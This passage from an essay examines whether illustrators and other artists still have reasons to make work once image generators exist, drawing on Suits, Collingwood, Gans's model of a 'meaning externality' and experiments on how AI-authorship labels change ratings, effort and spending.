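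No such procedure exists, but imagining one shows that some of the answers so far treat drawing as a means. If drawing matters because it builds judgment or turns an amateur into a professional, an artist who could get the same change overnight would no longer have that reason to draw. Collingwood's answer is less vulnerable to this objection, though a machine that could tell people exactly what they feel would threaten it too.

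Bostrom thinks some reasons would remain even then. People could still enjoy an activity or value doing it for its own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes by adopting goals that require their own effort. Someone who resolves to draw a night market unaided can't use a machine to reach that goal, however good the technology becomes. Other people could also give someone a purpose by wanting that person in particular to do something, as a child might want a birthday card her grandfather made himself. The illustrator's situation is much less extreme. The machine can make the picture, but she still has to practise to learn to see, and she still has to earn a living.

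### Does art become a pastime?

Artists rarely work only for the sake of working. Someone drawing a bear for a children's book wants children to laugh at it, and she redraws its face nine times because the first eight weren't funny. If children laugh just as much at generated bears, she can still make the ninth face funnier than the eighth, but children no longer need her to. If she then says she draws for the sake of drawing, she resembles a man who keeps digging a well after his village gets piped water and says the digging keeps him fit. It does, but it has become a pastime, and she may have given up a pension to do something more than that.

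Comparing art to games makes the problem worse. A 2019 New Statesman article on Suits argued that because a game's goal, such as getting a ball into a hole, has no value in itself, all of the game's value apart from the fun lies in meeting the challenge. The article grouped art with curing disease, as something worth having anyway and more admirable when it is hard to achieve. If art becomes a game, it loses the value that the finished work has in itself.

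Suits saw that people would mind this. Near the end of *The Grasshopper*, the title character has a vision in which the inhabitants of Utopia decide that their lives are scarcely worth living if they are only playing games. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than houses made by computers, and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again. In the end they ban the computers. This may be uncomfortable for an artist who is certain that hand-drawn pictures are better than generated ones but can't tell them apart. Suits also thought that Utopia would have no art, because people without troubles would have nothing to make it about. That reason doesn't apply to illustrators now, who still have troubles. Archer and Wildman, in *Playing with Art in Suits' Utopia*, reply that some games involve engaging with artworks, so Utopians who played them would still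 have art.

Collingwood doesn't support making art for its own sake, at least when the artist keeps it private. He noted that some painters would not exhibit and some poets would not publish, but he thought none of them was of the highest quality. Artists can deceive themselves about whether they have really expressed anything, so they look at other people's faces to find out. He compared working without an audience to a dress rehearsal, where the actors do everything right but every line falls flat in the empty theatre.

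One reply uses the distinction between a goal and a purpose, which Nguyen applies to looking at art in *Art Is a Game*. A goal is what you aim at while doing something, and a purpose is your reason for doing it. When he goes climbing, his goal is to reach the top and his purpose is to quiet his mind, which works only if he properly tries to reach the top. If he falls off all day but comes home refreshed, the day was a success. The person drawing the bear can likewise try as hard as she can to make it funny, because that aim shapes the work, without believing that more funny bears are needed. Drawing in this way, unlike doodling, involves caring about the result.

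The bear also differs from the well in a way that helps her. A basketball hoop matters only inside the game, but a funny drawing is still funny when there are a thousand others. The machine's pictures only make hers less scarce, so it is an exaggeration to say that the product no longer matters. Her drawing may matter as much as ever to whoever looks at it, but she loses the thought that they would otherwise have gone without one.

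This reply has a practical weakness. People can take up a goal for an evening of board games and then drop it, but it is harder to drop a goal they have spent ten years training for. Someone who went into illustration to give children something they lacked can't just decide that her purpose was the struggle all along. She might come to feel that way after a few years, or she might stop drawing.

Expression offers a different reply, because it depends on who makes the work. If the illustrator wants to get clear about what she felt at a night market, other good pictures of night markets don't make hers unnecessary, just as other people's diaries are no reason to stop keeping your own. She learns something true by making the picture, so the work is more than a pastime. It needn't be difficult, and a quick sketch may do it better than a finished painting. But this reply covers only some of what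 artists do. Someone skilled at drawing a clear diagram of a bicycle gear, or a bear that makes strangers laugh, may have little of her own to express in the work. By Collingwood's standard her work is craft, which a machine can replace.

The reply that relies least on theory is that amateurs already make art for its own sake. Four friends who meet on Thursdays to play a Beethoven quartet can hear it played far better on their phones. They still argue about tempo and are ashamed of their wrong notes, and they seem to have no trouble wanting to play well, though nobody needs them to. Their playing is a pastime, but that doesn't imply their evenings are empty, and for some of them the quartet is the most important part of the week.

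Amateurs also play for each other, and perhaps once a year for their families. They are therefore good evidence that an artist can manage with a tiny audience, though they hardly show that she can do without one. Collingwood accepted that an artist's public might consist of only a few friends. Those friends can tell her whether a picture works, but they won't console a professional who already shows them everything she draws and wanted strangers to see it too.

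## Knowing that one's work is needed

A professional who wants strangers to see her work often also wants to be needed, in the sense that they would have nothing to look at without her. A generator can remove that need, as it did for the person drawing the funny bear, even if nobody ever uses it in her place.

Economists have rarely tried to model this kind of loss. Susskind (2023) points out in *Work and meaning in the age of AI* that the textbook theory of labour still follows Adam Smith in treating effort purely as a cost. Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, instead considers jobs in which workers value, besides their pay, producing something useful and knowing that it depends on their own contribution. A credible machine alternative does not reduce the value of producing something useful, because a picture that helps readers follow an article still helps them. It does weaken the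 sense of being needed, because a machine could have supplied the picture.

In *AI won’t steal your job, just make it meaningless*, Danaher argues, much as he did with Nyholm, that technology can spoil the jobs people keep. But in Gans's model, the employer doesn't have to buy the machine.

### A machine that nobody has bought

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a magazine employs an illustrator for whom other work would be worth 100, so she will stay only if this job is worth as much. Knowing that her pictures are useful is worth 10 to her, and knowing that they depend on her is worth another 20, so the magazine has to pay her 70. A machine that makes equally good pictures would cost 80, so the magazine has no reason to use it.

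Then the machine's developer demonstrates it in public. The illustrator's pictures are as useful as before, but the magazine could now fill its pages without her, and the 20 drops to 5. At her old wage the job is worth only 85 to her, so the magazine must raise her pay to 85 to keep her.

| | Before the demonstration | After the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of being useful | 10 | 10 |
| Worth of making a difference | 20 | 5 |
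| Wage that brings the job to 100 | 70 | 85 |
| Cost of the machine | 80 | 80 |
| Cheaper for the magazine | Illustrator | Machine |

After the demonstration, the illustrator enjoys the job less, so she charges more for it. The machine replaces her as a result, although it is no better or cheaper than before.

Gans points out that a developer may therefore profit from demonstrating a machine before licensing it. If the machine costs the developer 80 to supply and the magazine pays 84 for it, the developer makes 4. The magazine gets the same pictures for 14 more than it used to pay. The illustrator moves to other work worth 100 to her, the same as her old job. Together the three are 10 worse off. Gans calls this harm a "meaning externality", an externality being a cost that falls on people who had no say in the decision. It can reach even a magazine that refuses on principle to print generated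 pictures, which would still have to pay its illustrators 85.

The illustrator loses nothing in this version, which is hard to believe. That result depends on her wage rising by the full 15. Gans also considers wages that adjust only partly, which leaves workers bearing some of the loss. Suppose changing jobs would be a nuisance, and the magazine offers her 78. She stays, 7 worse off than before, because the machine still costs more at 80. If the magazine had to compensate her fully, she would cost 85 and it would use the machine instead.

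Full compensation also requires her to have a better job to go to. If her alternative is drawing for another magazine, the demonstration has taken 15 from that job too. She can't threaten to leave for it, so her wage stays at 70 and she bears the whole loss. Only someone who could switch to work the machine hasn't affected, such as teaching small children, is well placed to ask for more. Any raise would also have to outweigh the more familiar tendency of a cheap substitute to lower pay.

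Gans distinguishes the machine's technical quality from its salience, meaning how prominent it is in people's minds. Better quality does some good because it improves the output, but greater salience alone only weakens the human work. For example, an advertising campaign for a year-old image generator doesn't improve any pictures, but it may remind many illustrators that their clients could do without them.

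Meaningful work requires a good reason to feel needed, not only the feeling, which raises the question of what the illustrator has lost. If the machine could already do her job the week before the demonstration, the magazine could already have managed without her, and the demonstration only corrected her mistaken belief that it couldn't. Salience therefore explains why she might want a raise or hand in her notice, but it can't remove a reason that had already gone. A demonstration that exaggerates what the machine can do would also mislead her, making her feel dispensable while the magazine still needed her.

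### Artists who work for themselves

Most of this concerns employees, but many artists are freelancers. If our illustrator is one, she sells each picture for 70 and gets the same 10 and 20 from making it. After the demonstration, a commission is worth 85 to her instead of 100, and her client has no reason to make up the difference because the picture is the same. She would have to charge 85 to recover the full 15, but the client can use the machine for 80. If enough freelancers quit, those who remain might be able to charge a little more, but never more than 80, so she could recover at most 10 of the 15 she lost.

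Employers can also make up for the loss without money. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, by the economists who ran an experiment on AI and creative work, advises employers to make each person's contribution visible and to give workers real responsibility for the final output. An art director could do this for an illustrator in the same office, but a freelancer who gets her briefs by email usually gets no feedback from the magazine except payment.

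An artist who sells nothing can't get compensation from anyone, but nobody can save money by replacing her with a machine either. How much she loses depends on whether anyone was relying on her. A retired man who paints watercolours may never have thought the world was short of them, in which case he had little sense of being needed to lose. The woman who has painted the scenery for the village pantomime every winter since 1998, unpaid, could lose more, because the committee could now print a forest backdrop instead of asking her to paint one.

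### An experiment with slogans

The economists Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, whose advice to employers Brookings published, tested whether people care less about a task when they think AI has done the creative part (*When AI Does the Work*, 2026). In early 2025 they ran the same experiment with 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands, all from nationally representative survey panels.

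Participants learned that many people drink too little water and that they would help choose a slogan for a health campaign. They rated how meaningful they found this task from 1 to 7, then judged three slogans for creativity and persuasiveness. All participants saw the same slogans, but half read that a marketing professional had written them and half that AI-powered marketing software had. Participants then rated the task's meaning again, and finally the researchers invited them to suggest a slogan of their own.

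The AI label lowered the meaning of the task by about 0.07 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), or less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The effect was so small that it was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the data from both countries. In the Netherlands, ratings also fell by nearly half a point among people who believed that a professional had written the slogans. Reading three slogans about water apparently made the task less meaningful than the AI label did.

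The effect on effort was larger. About 26% of participants offered a slogan of their own, and the AI label lowered that share by 3.4 percentage points, or about 13%. Most of the drop came from the Dutch sample, where the share fell by about 4.5 points. It fell by less than one point in the American sample, but the difference between the countries could be due to chance.

Participants in both groups had equal reason to doubt that the campaign needed a fourth slogan, since either a professional or the software had already written three. If people held back more after the software, a machine may discourage them in a way that a skilled human doesn't.

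It is less clear that they held back because they felt unneeded. Nikolova and colleagues say that their design can't separate worry about losing jobs from a weaker sense of owning the task or from fewer chances for self-expression. Another of their results fits badly with Gans's explanation, in which the machine does harm because it is a credible alternative. People who saw the AI label trusted the author less to write a good slogan, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. If they thought that software wrote poor slogans, they had more reason to think the campaign needed theirs. Perhaps they thought less of a campaign that left its slogans to software, and didn't feel like helping it.

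An earlier experiment found the opposite effect on effort. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans a short story by OpenAI's language model GPT-4 about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. Half knew that a machine had written it, and the others believed that it was by a published author. The story broke off in the middle, and those willing to work for the ending read it and later spent one minute copying out a text. Participants who knew that a machine had written the story copied 19.4% more words.

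The two measures of effort are very different. People had to copy text to read the story's ending, and only those who had agreed to do so copied any. Abel and Johnson counted the words mainly to check whether the AI group felt cheated by the story, and it seems they didn't. The copying was just as necessary when a machine had written the story. Offering a slogan is voluntary and requires an idea, so it is closer to what an artist does when she starts a picture that no one has asked for. It would make sense if AI left dutiful effort alone and discouraged people from volunteering ideas, but there is only one experiment of each kind.

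Neither experiment was about artists. Most people in the slogan study had probably never written a slogan before and had nothing at stake. An illustrator with ten years of practice has far more to lose from thinking that nobody needs her pictures, but she also has more reasons to carry on, since she likes drawing and is good at it. The experiment doesn't show which of these would matter more.

### What people would take to give up their jobs

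In Gans's model, a job that has lost some of its meaning must pay a higher wage. The same loss should also make people willing to give up the job for less. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, has data on this from a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. He asked those with jobs whether they would quit for a guaranteed income worth 60% of their salary. If they refused, he raised the offer by ten percentage points at a time, up to 120%.

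About three quarters would leave for their full salary or less, but a fifth refused even 120% of it. Jacobs also sorted workers by what they said mattered most in a job. A third put purpose, learning or contributing to society first, and 23% of this group refused every offer, compared with 14% of those who cared most about pay and benefits. These priorities were spread fairly evenly across income levels and between office and manual work. The Indian sample, which came from an online survey and contained mostly educated city workers, had the highest refusal rate, 29%.

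Jacobs found that the youngest workers asked for the least, even though they have the most promotions ahead of them. This makes it less likely that people refuse because they expect a promotion, and more likely that many value something in the job itself. The survey doesn't show that they value being needed. They could as easily value the chance to learn, or the work itself.

Workers who thought AI was likely to replace them asked for less money to leave their jobs. For each additional standard deviation of expected threat, they asked for two to four percentage points less of their salary. This matches the direction of the invented example, in which the illustrator would want 100 to give up her job before the demonstration and 85 after it, at the same wage.

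A simpler explanation is that someone who expects to lose her job in five years would welcome a guaranteed income, whatever she thinks about meaning. But that would be equally true of people who work mainly for the money, and their asking price fell by only 2.1 points per standard deviation, against 3.4 for those who valued purpose most. This gives some support to the idea that the threat of AI takes something besides money out of a job. The largest fall, 4.0 points, was among people who valued belonging and company at work, which is different from knowing that the work depends on you. Jacobs, who works at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey, says that he can't tell which way the influence runs. Pessimistic people may both fear AI and ask for less. The estimates also leave out the fifth of workers who turned down every offer, who are presumably the most attached to their jobs.

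### Replaceable by other people

An illustrator could object that nobody needed her in the first place. If she had turned down the night market in 2015, the art director would have called someone else and got a picture about as good. Her work made hardly any difference to what appeared in the magazine, so a machine can't have taken much away from her. Most art is needed even less. No one is waiting for an unknown writer's first novel, and if it never appears, readers will read something else without noticing. On this view the 20 in the example was a flattering mistake, and artists who feel its loss never had it.

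The argument is right about many artists, and it is a good reason to doubt that AI has made art pointless by making artists replaceable. Most commercial illustrators were replaceable before AI, so if that were enough to make work pointless, very little commercial illustration would ever have had a point.

Being replaced by a machine is slightly different from being replaced by another person. When an illustrator turned down a job, the next one might have been busy, expensive or bad at drawing rain, so the refusal made some difference, even if only a day's delay. A generator is never busy, so refusing now makes less difference.

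A bigger change is that the work no longer has to be done by a person. In 1925 any competent pianist could have replaced the one who accompanied films at a particular cinema, but the cinema did need a pianist. A few years later it didn't. A nurse who knows that a colleague could cover her shift can still reasonably take some satisfaction in being one of the people needed to run the ward. Illustrators could think of themselves in this way for as long as magazines had no other source of drawings. Competition from other illustrators didn't change that, because magazines still needed illustrators, but an image generator can remove that need.

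It is debatable how much being needed as part of a group is worth to one person. She was one among thousands, and the trade would have been fine without her. Still, people do seem to value it. A volunteer firefighter may be proud of belonging to the brigade even in a year when the others could have managed every call. Being needed in this way was probably worth something to illustrators, though less than they would like to believe.

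When a human rival takes a commission, the rival also gets the two days of drawing. The illustrator may resent this, but someone still gets the pleasure and the practice, and next month it may be her turn. If the art director uses the generator, nobody gets that pleasure or practice.

### Doing without being needed

Many people get by without feeling needed at work. Susskind cites a survey of seventeen advanced economies in which only a quarter of adults mentioned their occupation when asked what gives their life meaning, and British surveys in which almost 40% thought their jobs made no meaningful contribution to the world. The link between work and meaning has also changed over time. Plato and Aristotle both thought citizens should not work as artisans, so a Greek of their class would have found it strange to look for self-respect in making pots.

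*Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) describes a common reply to worries about AI, which is that people can get what work gave them from other activities, often better ones. Marienthal, an Austrian village that sociologists studied in the early 1930s, is a discouraging example. After the local flax mill closed, three quarters of the families had nobody in work. Despite having much more free time, the villagers borrowed fewer library books, dropped out of political parties and walked more slowly in the street. Losing their incomes during a depression might be enough to explain this, though Susskind notes that later studies find a substantial fall in wellbeing among unemployed people even after allowing for lost income.

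Art is one of the activities people were supposed to turn to if machines took their jobs, so the automation of art poses a particular difficulty. *All Play and No Work?*, a philosophy paper, considers the possibility that AI will do intrinsically valuable work such as art and research more efficiently than people, which might make it pointless for people to do it. The paper treats this as a harder problem than the automation of jobs that were only a means to something else. A clerk who loses a dull job can take up painting, but that suggestion doesn't help a painter. *When does AI threaten the meaning of human activities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the worry to sports, games and parenting. The media theorist Manovich, in *The Future of Art?*, wonders whether making art has already served its function in human evolution and might gradually fade from our lives.

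These worries are most serious for artists who began in order to supply something other people lacked. The retired man with his watercolours was not making up for a shortage, and whether painting once served an evolutionary function has no bearing on whether he should paint this weekend. But suppose a woman draws comics with a deaf heroine because she never found one as a child. Other illustrators were unlikely to do it, so she was needed, far more than the illustrator of the night market was. Now any parent can ask a generator for such a comic and have it before bedtime. The parent has to think of asking, though, and a child who has never seen a deaf heroine may not know to ask for one. The artist may still be needed to notice that such comics are missing, even if other people can now make them.

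Machines hardly change how much some amateurs are needed. The friends who play Beethoven on Thursdays can't play a quartet without their viola player. They could play along with a recording of her part, but they would rather wait until she gets back from holiday, because they want to spend the evening with her.

A paid commission can be better evidence that an artist's work is wanted now that machines can make similar work. *Our Servants Will Do That For Us*, an online essay, asks artists how much of their audience would leave if a machine could instantly produce works of equal aesthetic value for almost nothing. The people who would stay with an illustrator are those who want a picture from her, or at least from a person. In 2015, a commission showed only that a magazine had a page to fill and liked her portfolio. An art director who pays her now could have had a picture for nothing, so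 the commission suggests that somebody wants her work in particular, unless the art director hasn't tried a generator yet.

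## What audiences value in human work

An art director may hire an illustrator because she wants a picture made by a person, but the magazine's readers see only the picture. Most artists make things for an audience, so it matters to them whether that audience would mind learning that no person made the work.

### Two red canvases

The American philosopher Arthur Danto imagined a gallery of identical-looking square red canvases. One is a history painting of the Red Sea, just after the water has closed over the Egyptians. Another is a Moscow landscape called *Red Square*. Another is not an artwork, just a thing painted red. It makes sense to ask whether the first depicts its subject well, but not whether the last does. Danto concluded that the difference between an artwork and an ordinary object need not be visible.

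In *Synthetic Disenchantment* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Julia Minarik, a doctoral student in philosophy, considers two canvases that look identical. A person painted one, and an image generator made the other. When she learns which is which, she values the machine's canvas less, and she asks whether she is right to.

Origin can change a thing's value. A counterfeit dollar bill is worth nothing, however good it looks. But the law settles the value of money, so Minarik needs a separate argument for art. She argues that when we call a work creative, we credit its creator with making choices. The creator explored a direction because she suspected something was there, rather than just following instructions or acting at random. Viewers rarely see this happen, so they infer it from the finished work, much as Dutton's listener credits a pianist with what his fingers did. People who don't know chess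 can't recognize a brilliant move because they don't know what else the player might have done.

One reason Minarik gives for valuing a human's canvas more than a machine's is that we can reconstruct a person's choices and perhaps use them ourselves. To make a picture like the fake Polaroid a generator gave her, she would have to use an old camera in cold weather to get the blue-green tint, then bend one corner of the print. She knows what that would be like. The generator started from random noise and removed it step by step, which no person could do.

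After AlphaGo, professional Go players improved by studying a machine that doesn't find moves the way they do. An illustrator could likewise borrow the lighting from a generated street scene without knowing how the software produced it.

Minarik's other reason is that people make things as part of finding out together what is worth caring about. Someone notices something and shows it to the others, and they enjoy it together. A machine takes no pleasure in what it makes, so it isn't taking part. This would explain why someone can like a generated picture and still feel let down on learning where it came from, having thought another person was sharing it with them.

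This reason seems sound, but it covers only some pictures. Minarik accepts that a medical breakthrough is just as valuable if a machine makes it, and a diagram showing how to fit a bicycle gear is more like the breakthrough than like the red canvas. The reason also favours human artists in general, not any particular one. A reader who wants a night market drawn by a person has a reason to prefer the illustrator to a generator, but another illustrator would do as well.

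### What a label does to a rating

To test whether other people react as Minarik does, psychologists have changed the origin label, which identifies a work as made by a person, AI or both. Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, showed 30 pictures to two groups of about 150 people. All the pictures came from an AI art website, but for each viewer the researchers randomly chose about half and falsely labeled them "human-created".

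Viewers rated pictures higher when they were labeled as human-made. In Bellaiche's first group, the label raised ratings by 0.17 standard deviations for liking and 0.22 for beauty, but by 0.47 for profundity and 0.61 for monetary value. The label therefore affected viewers' pleasure less than the meaning they saw in a picture. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a 2025 review, describes a similar pattern for human art, where information about the artist raises non-experts' interest and understanding more than their pleasure. In Bellaiche's second group, the human label raised ratings most when viewers thought a picture had taken a lot of effort.

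The largest set of experiments is on creative writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports sixteen experiments with 27,491 people. Across the full series, readers consistently rated the same text lower when they thought AI had written it, by an average of 6.2% according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. An early version of the work, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), had found no meaningful effect on short stories.

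Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, describes how the researchers then tried to get rid of the effect. They switched between poetry and prose, and between human characters and aliens, animals or robots. They had some participants read articles about how capable machines were, and gave the software a name and a gender. None of these changes reliably reduced the effect. Readers judged a story just as harshly when told that a person had written it with AI as a tool, even when it was really a prize-winning story by a human author.

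Perceived authenticity explained the lower ratings better than the other factors the researchers measured, including effort and emotional depth. This partly supports Minarik, but "authentic" is vague, and some readers who called a story inauthentic may have meant only that a machine wrote it.

### Paying for a human maker

Experiments with real money are a better guide than ratings to what artists can expect, because lowering a rating costs a reader nothing. Abel and Johnson stopped a story in the middle and let readers give up part of a 50-cent bonus to see the ending. Readers who knew a machine had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower than the other group did, but the amounts the two groups offered differed by only 0.2 cents on average. Both groups were also willing to work for about the same time to read on.

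About 37% of participants said they would pay more for a human author. Most of them said human writing was more meaningful, and nearly two thirds said they cared about writers' livelihoods. Yet the AI label made no significant difference to these participants' offers. They may have overestimated how much human authorship mattered to them, or they may have been willing to pay to find out what happened to the professor in the story, whoever wrote it. The experiment didn't test whether they would have started a story with an AI label.

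In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) built a market with 1,025 participants and more than 1,600 computer games. People designed games by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent, and an AI also designed games on its own. Buyers named the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play a redesigned game for at least a minute instead of a plain one. The computer drew a random price, and buyers got the game only if the price was below their limit, so they had no reason to misstate it.

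In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human designers'. Games by creative professionals, recruited later, also did worse than the AI's. Buyers who saw no labels valued the AI's games at 6.8 cents more than the human ones. Those who saw labels identifying the games a person had designed valued the AI's at 6.0 cents more, and the difference between the two groups could easily be chance. Buyers had noticed the labels, since they remembered them correctly for 93% of the games. Telling them that their money would go to the human designer didn't improve results for the human games either.

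This result counts against the idea that a "made by a person" label helps sell pictures, but the human contribution to these games was quite small. The AI wrote all the code, and amateurs typed about 60 words of instructions per game, so buyers who care about human work may have found little of it to prefer. They were also paying to play a stranger's game for only a minute. Conlon and Schwardmann think their results apply to ordinary mid-level creative jobs, and less clearly to music or books. They also say that letting buyers get to know a maker might work better than a label.

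Nearly nine in ten of the study's designers enjoyed the work at least moderately, and about eight in ten were at least moderately proud of their games. They expected to outsell the AI until they read its ideas. After watching it design a game, they made games that players found more creative, but were slightly less proud of them and slightly less willing to pay to have them on a public website. Their enjoyment didn't change significantly. The effects on pride were small and only just statistically significant, but they suggest that a better machine makes people less keen to show their work before it reduces their enjoyment.

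### What people play and buy

Streaming data show what people choose to hear outside of research studies. According to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), the service receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. In GBH's *AI generated music is here to stay* (2025), Deezer's Moussallam explains that people collect payouts by inventing artists and using bots to play the songs. If the 85% still held, real people listening to AI tracks would account for less than half a percent of all streams.

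In 2025, Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer* put AI music's share of listening on the service at about 0.5%. That share is growing, and it is weak evidence that listeners don't want machine music. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so most listeners never come across them. Most new songs by people also get very few plays, and they compete with decades of older music. A fair test would compare AI songs with human songs released in the same week with the same promotion.

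People who switch to Deezer from other streaming services have often been listening to AI music without realising it. In a survey that Deezer published in November 2026, 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. But among more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, 57% had at least one such track. In June, Deezer (2026) had put the figure at 43%. One track in a large collection isn't much, and the survey covered different people from those who joined, but many listeners seem to keep AI songs they come across.

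In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon, none of which disclosed whether they contained AI text. Novels with more than a quarter of their text flagged as AI made up 20% of the titles and 12% of sales around publication. They sold fewer copies per title than the other novels, but their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the spring of 2026. Because buyers had no label to go by, these figures can't show how many would have minded the AI text.

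### Finding out who made it

A preference for human work protects an illustrator only if people can tell that her work is human. Without labels, people tend to guess from how much they like a picture. In the Astral Codex Ten picture test, Chen and colleagues found that people judged their own favourite to be human-made 77% of the time, compared with 55% when other participants judged the same pictures. This held equally for AI-made and human-made favourites. Even among those who most disliked AI art, about a third or more chose an AI picture as their favourite and believed a person had made it.

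One explanation is that people who are moved by a picture assume someone meant it. Another is that they may have picked their favourite from the pictures they had already judged human, since the question about favourites came last. But Chen and colleagues found the same link in a poetry experiment where readers rated each poem before guessing its author. Either way, people credit a good generated picture to an artist who doesn't exist, and they may mistake an illustrator's boring picture for a machine's.

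Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, searched 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers for suspicions that AI had written the book. Only about 4% of the reviews contained one, but 13 of the 37 reviews of books about generative AI did, and so did a few reviews of even gardening books. Some reviewers had evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" to mean that the writing was generic. An author can do little about the second kind of complaint, which can damage her reputation whether or not it is true.

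In the Deezer survey, 80% of people wanted labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. Deezer can label songs because its software recognises the output of the main music generators. Art buyers get less help from the law. Anny Shaw, writing for Art Basel, explains that the European Union's AI Act makes developers embed machine-readable markers in synthetic images, but galleries have to tell visitors only about works that count as deepfakes. Hand-drawn illustrations carry no equivalent marker to identify them as human work.

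In 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched a "Human Authored" mark. Writers can use it on a book after declaring that a person wrote the text, apart from minor help such as spell-checking. The mark gives readers someone to hold responsible if the declaration is false, but it depends on the writer's honesty. A finished novel can't be tested the way an inspector can test the soil on an organic farm. Publishers do sometimes act on suspicion, as Hachette did in 2026 when it cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* after an outside analysis found that it was largely AI-generated.

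The US Congress is considering a law that would make labelling compulsory, and Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school, warns that it could also prejudice audiences against the work it covers. In the experiments by Raj and colleagues, readers penalised writers who used AI as a tool as heavily as they penalised AI alone, so a writer who had a little help from AI would have good reason not to disclose it. The wording of a disclosure may matter, though. In a crowdfunding experiment in *How to Disclose?* (2026), people were more willing to pledge money when a creator's statement about using AI seemed authentic, but none of them actually had to pay.

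In *The Art of Mess in the AI Era*, the designer Debbie Millman (2026) suggests looking at the object itself for marks that painters leave behind, such as an abandoned line, a figure they moved several inches to the left, a smudged fingerprint, or uneven staples on the back. These marks used to be incidental, but she writes that people now treat them as evidence that someone stood at the canvas and changed their mind. She admits that AI can invent a thumbprint or a buried sketch, and expects mess to "prove very little" before long. Veblen's handmade irregularities had the same weakness. Millman expects provenance, the record of where a work came from, to matter more, along with a process that people can follow.

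Painters can prove they made their work more easily than illustrators can. A painting has one original with a history, which Benjamin called its aura, and a gallery can vouch for it. An illustrator's readers see only a printed page. She could publish her sketches, but a generator can make those too, so the most convincing evidence is probably drawing in front of people or having a reputation she would lose by lying. Shaw expects buyers to value authorship and reputation more as generated images multiply, but worries that a growing share of the money will go to a few famous artists.

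### Prejudice, snobbery or good judgement

Some of the preference for human work is prejudice. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, gave 556 people passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by the language model GPT-4, with no labels, correct labels or false ones. The labels could lead readers to praise a feature when they thought Queneau had written the passage and criticise the same feature when they thought a machine had. Raj and colleagues found that readers marked AI writing down even when judging qualities like coherence and logic, which don't depend on who wrote the text.

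A reader who says that a generated poem about grief doesn't come from anyone's grief is correct, but this is a judgement about the poem's origin, not its quality. Danto's visitors likewise aren't prejudiced for thinking differently about two canvases that look the same. It is a mistake, though, to judge a poem's rhymes differently because of where the poem came from. Most rating experiments don't separate the two judgements, so nobody knows how much of the 6.2% is error.

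Snobbery would explain why the label in Bellaiche's experiment affected a picture's supposed price more than anything else, and perhaps why preferences that people state firmly disappear when they pay in private. Abel and Johnson point out that some people may pay extra for human stories to be seen doing it. But snobbery usually depends on the human version being expensive or rare, and a child who wants her grandfather to draw the birthday card isn't showing off. Millman mentions a 2015 study in which people found handmade objects more attractive partly because they felt the objects contained the maker's love. That reason may be sentimental, but it concerns the maker rather than the price.

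People may also get used to machine work. The 2025 review of research on AI-generated art raises the possibility that viewers formed their low opinion from early AI images, in which case better ones might correct it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the label experiments showed people the same work under both labels, and Raj and colleagues saw the penalty last through about two years of data collection. Greater familiarity also hasn't made people everywhere more favorable to AI. In the Deezer survey, 84% of people in eight countries had used AI at least a few times, up twelve points in a year, but the share of Americans who called it a valuable tool for musicians fell by seventeen points to 37%. Over the same year, the share of streaming users across the eight countries who wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music fell from 45% to 41%. Deezer planned to offer such a filter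 by the end of 2026, and the number of people who switch it on will be better evidence than either figure.

The mistaken part of the preference will probably fade first, as people find that machine writing can be coherent and machine pictures beautiful. Minarik's reason would remain, because it never depended on the machine's work being worse, although she allows that people might one day accept AI as part of their community. Her reason would matter most to an audience that already knows the artist. A reader who has followed the illustrator for years wants to see what she does next, and a generator can't give him that. There are probably far fewer readers like him than people who say in surveys that they want labels, and an illustrator whose work appears in a magazine without her name may never find them.

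## What changes when the artist uses the machine

An illustrator whose readers don't know her name may decide she has little to lose by using an image generator. She keeps the commission and the magazine gets its picture sooner, but she spends her day differently. Philosophers who have argued about that difference have relied mostly on invented examples. Since 2024, researchers have also recorded illustrators working with and without a generator and asked people how they felt about a task after a machine had done part of it.

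### When to stop drawing

The most detailed recordings come from Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*. In August and September 2024, they asked 219 art students and professionals in China, averaging about 23 years old, to make two illustrations in one day. For each, participants got a short passage from a well-known novel and up to 150 minutes. Everyone drew the first picture without AI. Before the second, 168 of them had half an hour to learn Tiamat, a Chinese image generator comparable to Midjourney, and could then use it as much or as little as they liked. The other 51 drew again without AI, so that the researchers could separate the generator's effect from that of being tired or warmed up. The best pictures won prizes of up to 10,000 yuan.

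Participants recorded their screens or desks as they worked. The researchers took a snapshot of each picture every 15 minutes. Professors and experienced professionals scored the snapshots from 0 to 100 without knowing who had used AI. Plotting the average score against time gives a quality curve, which shows how good a picture typically is after a given amount of work.

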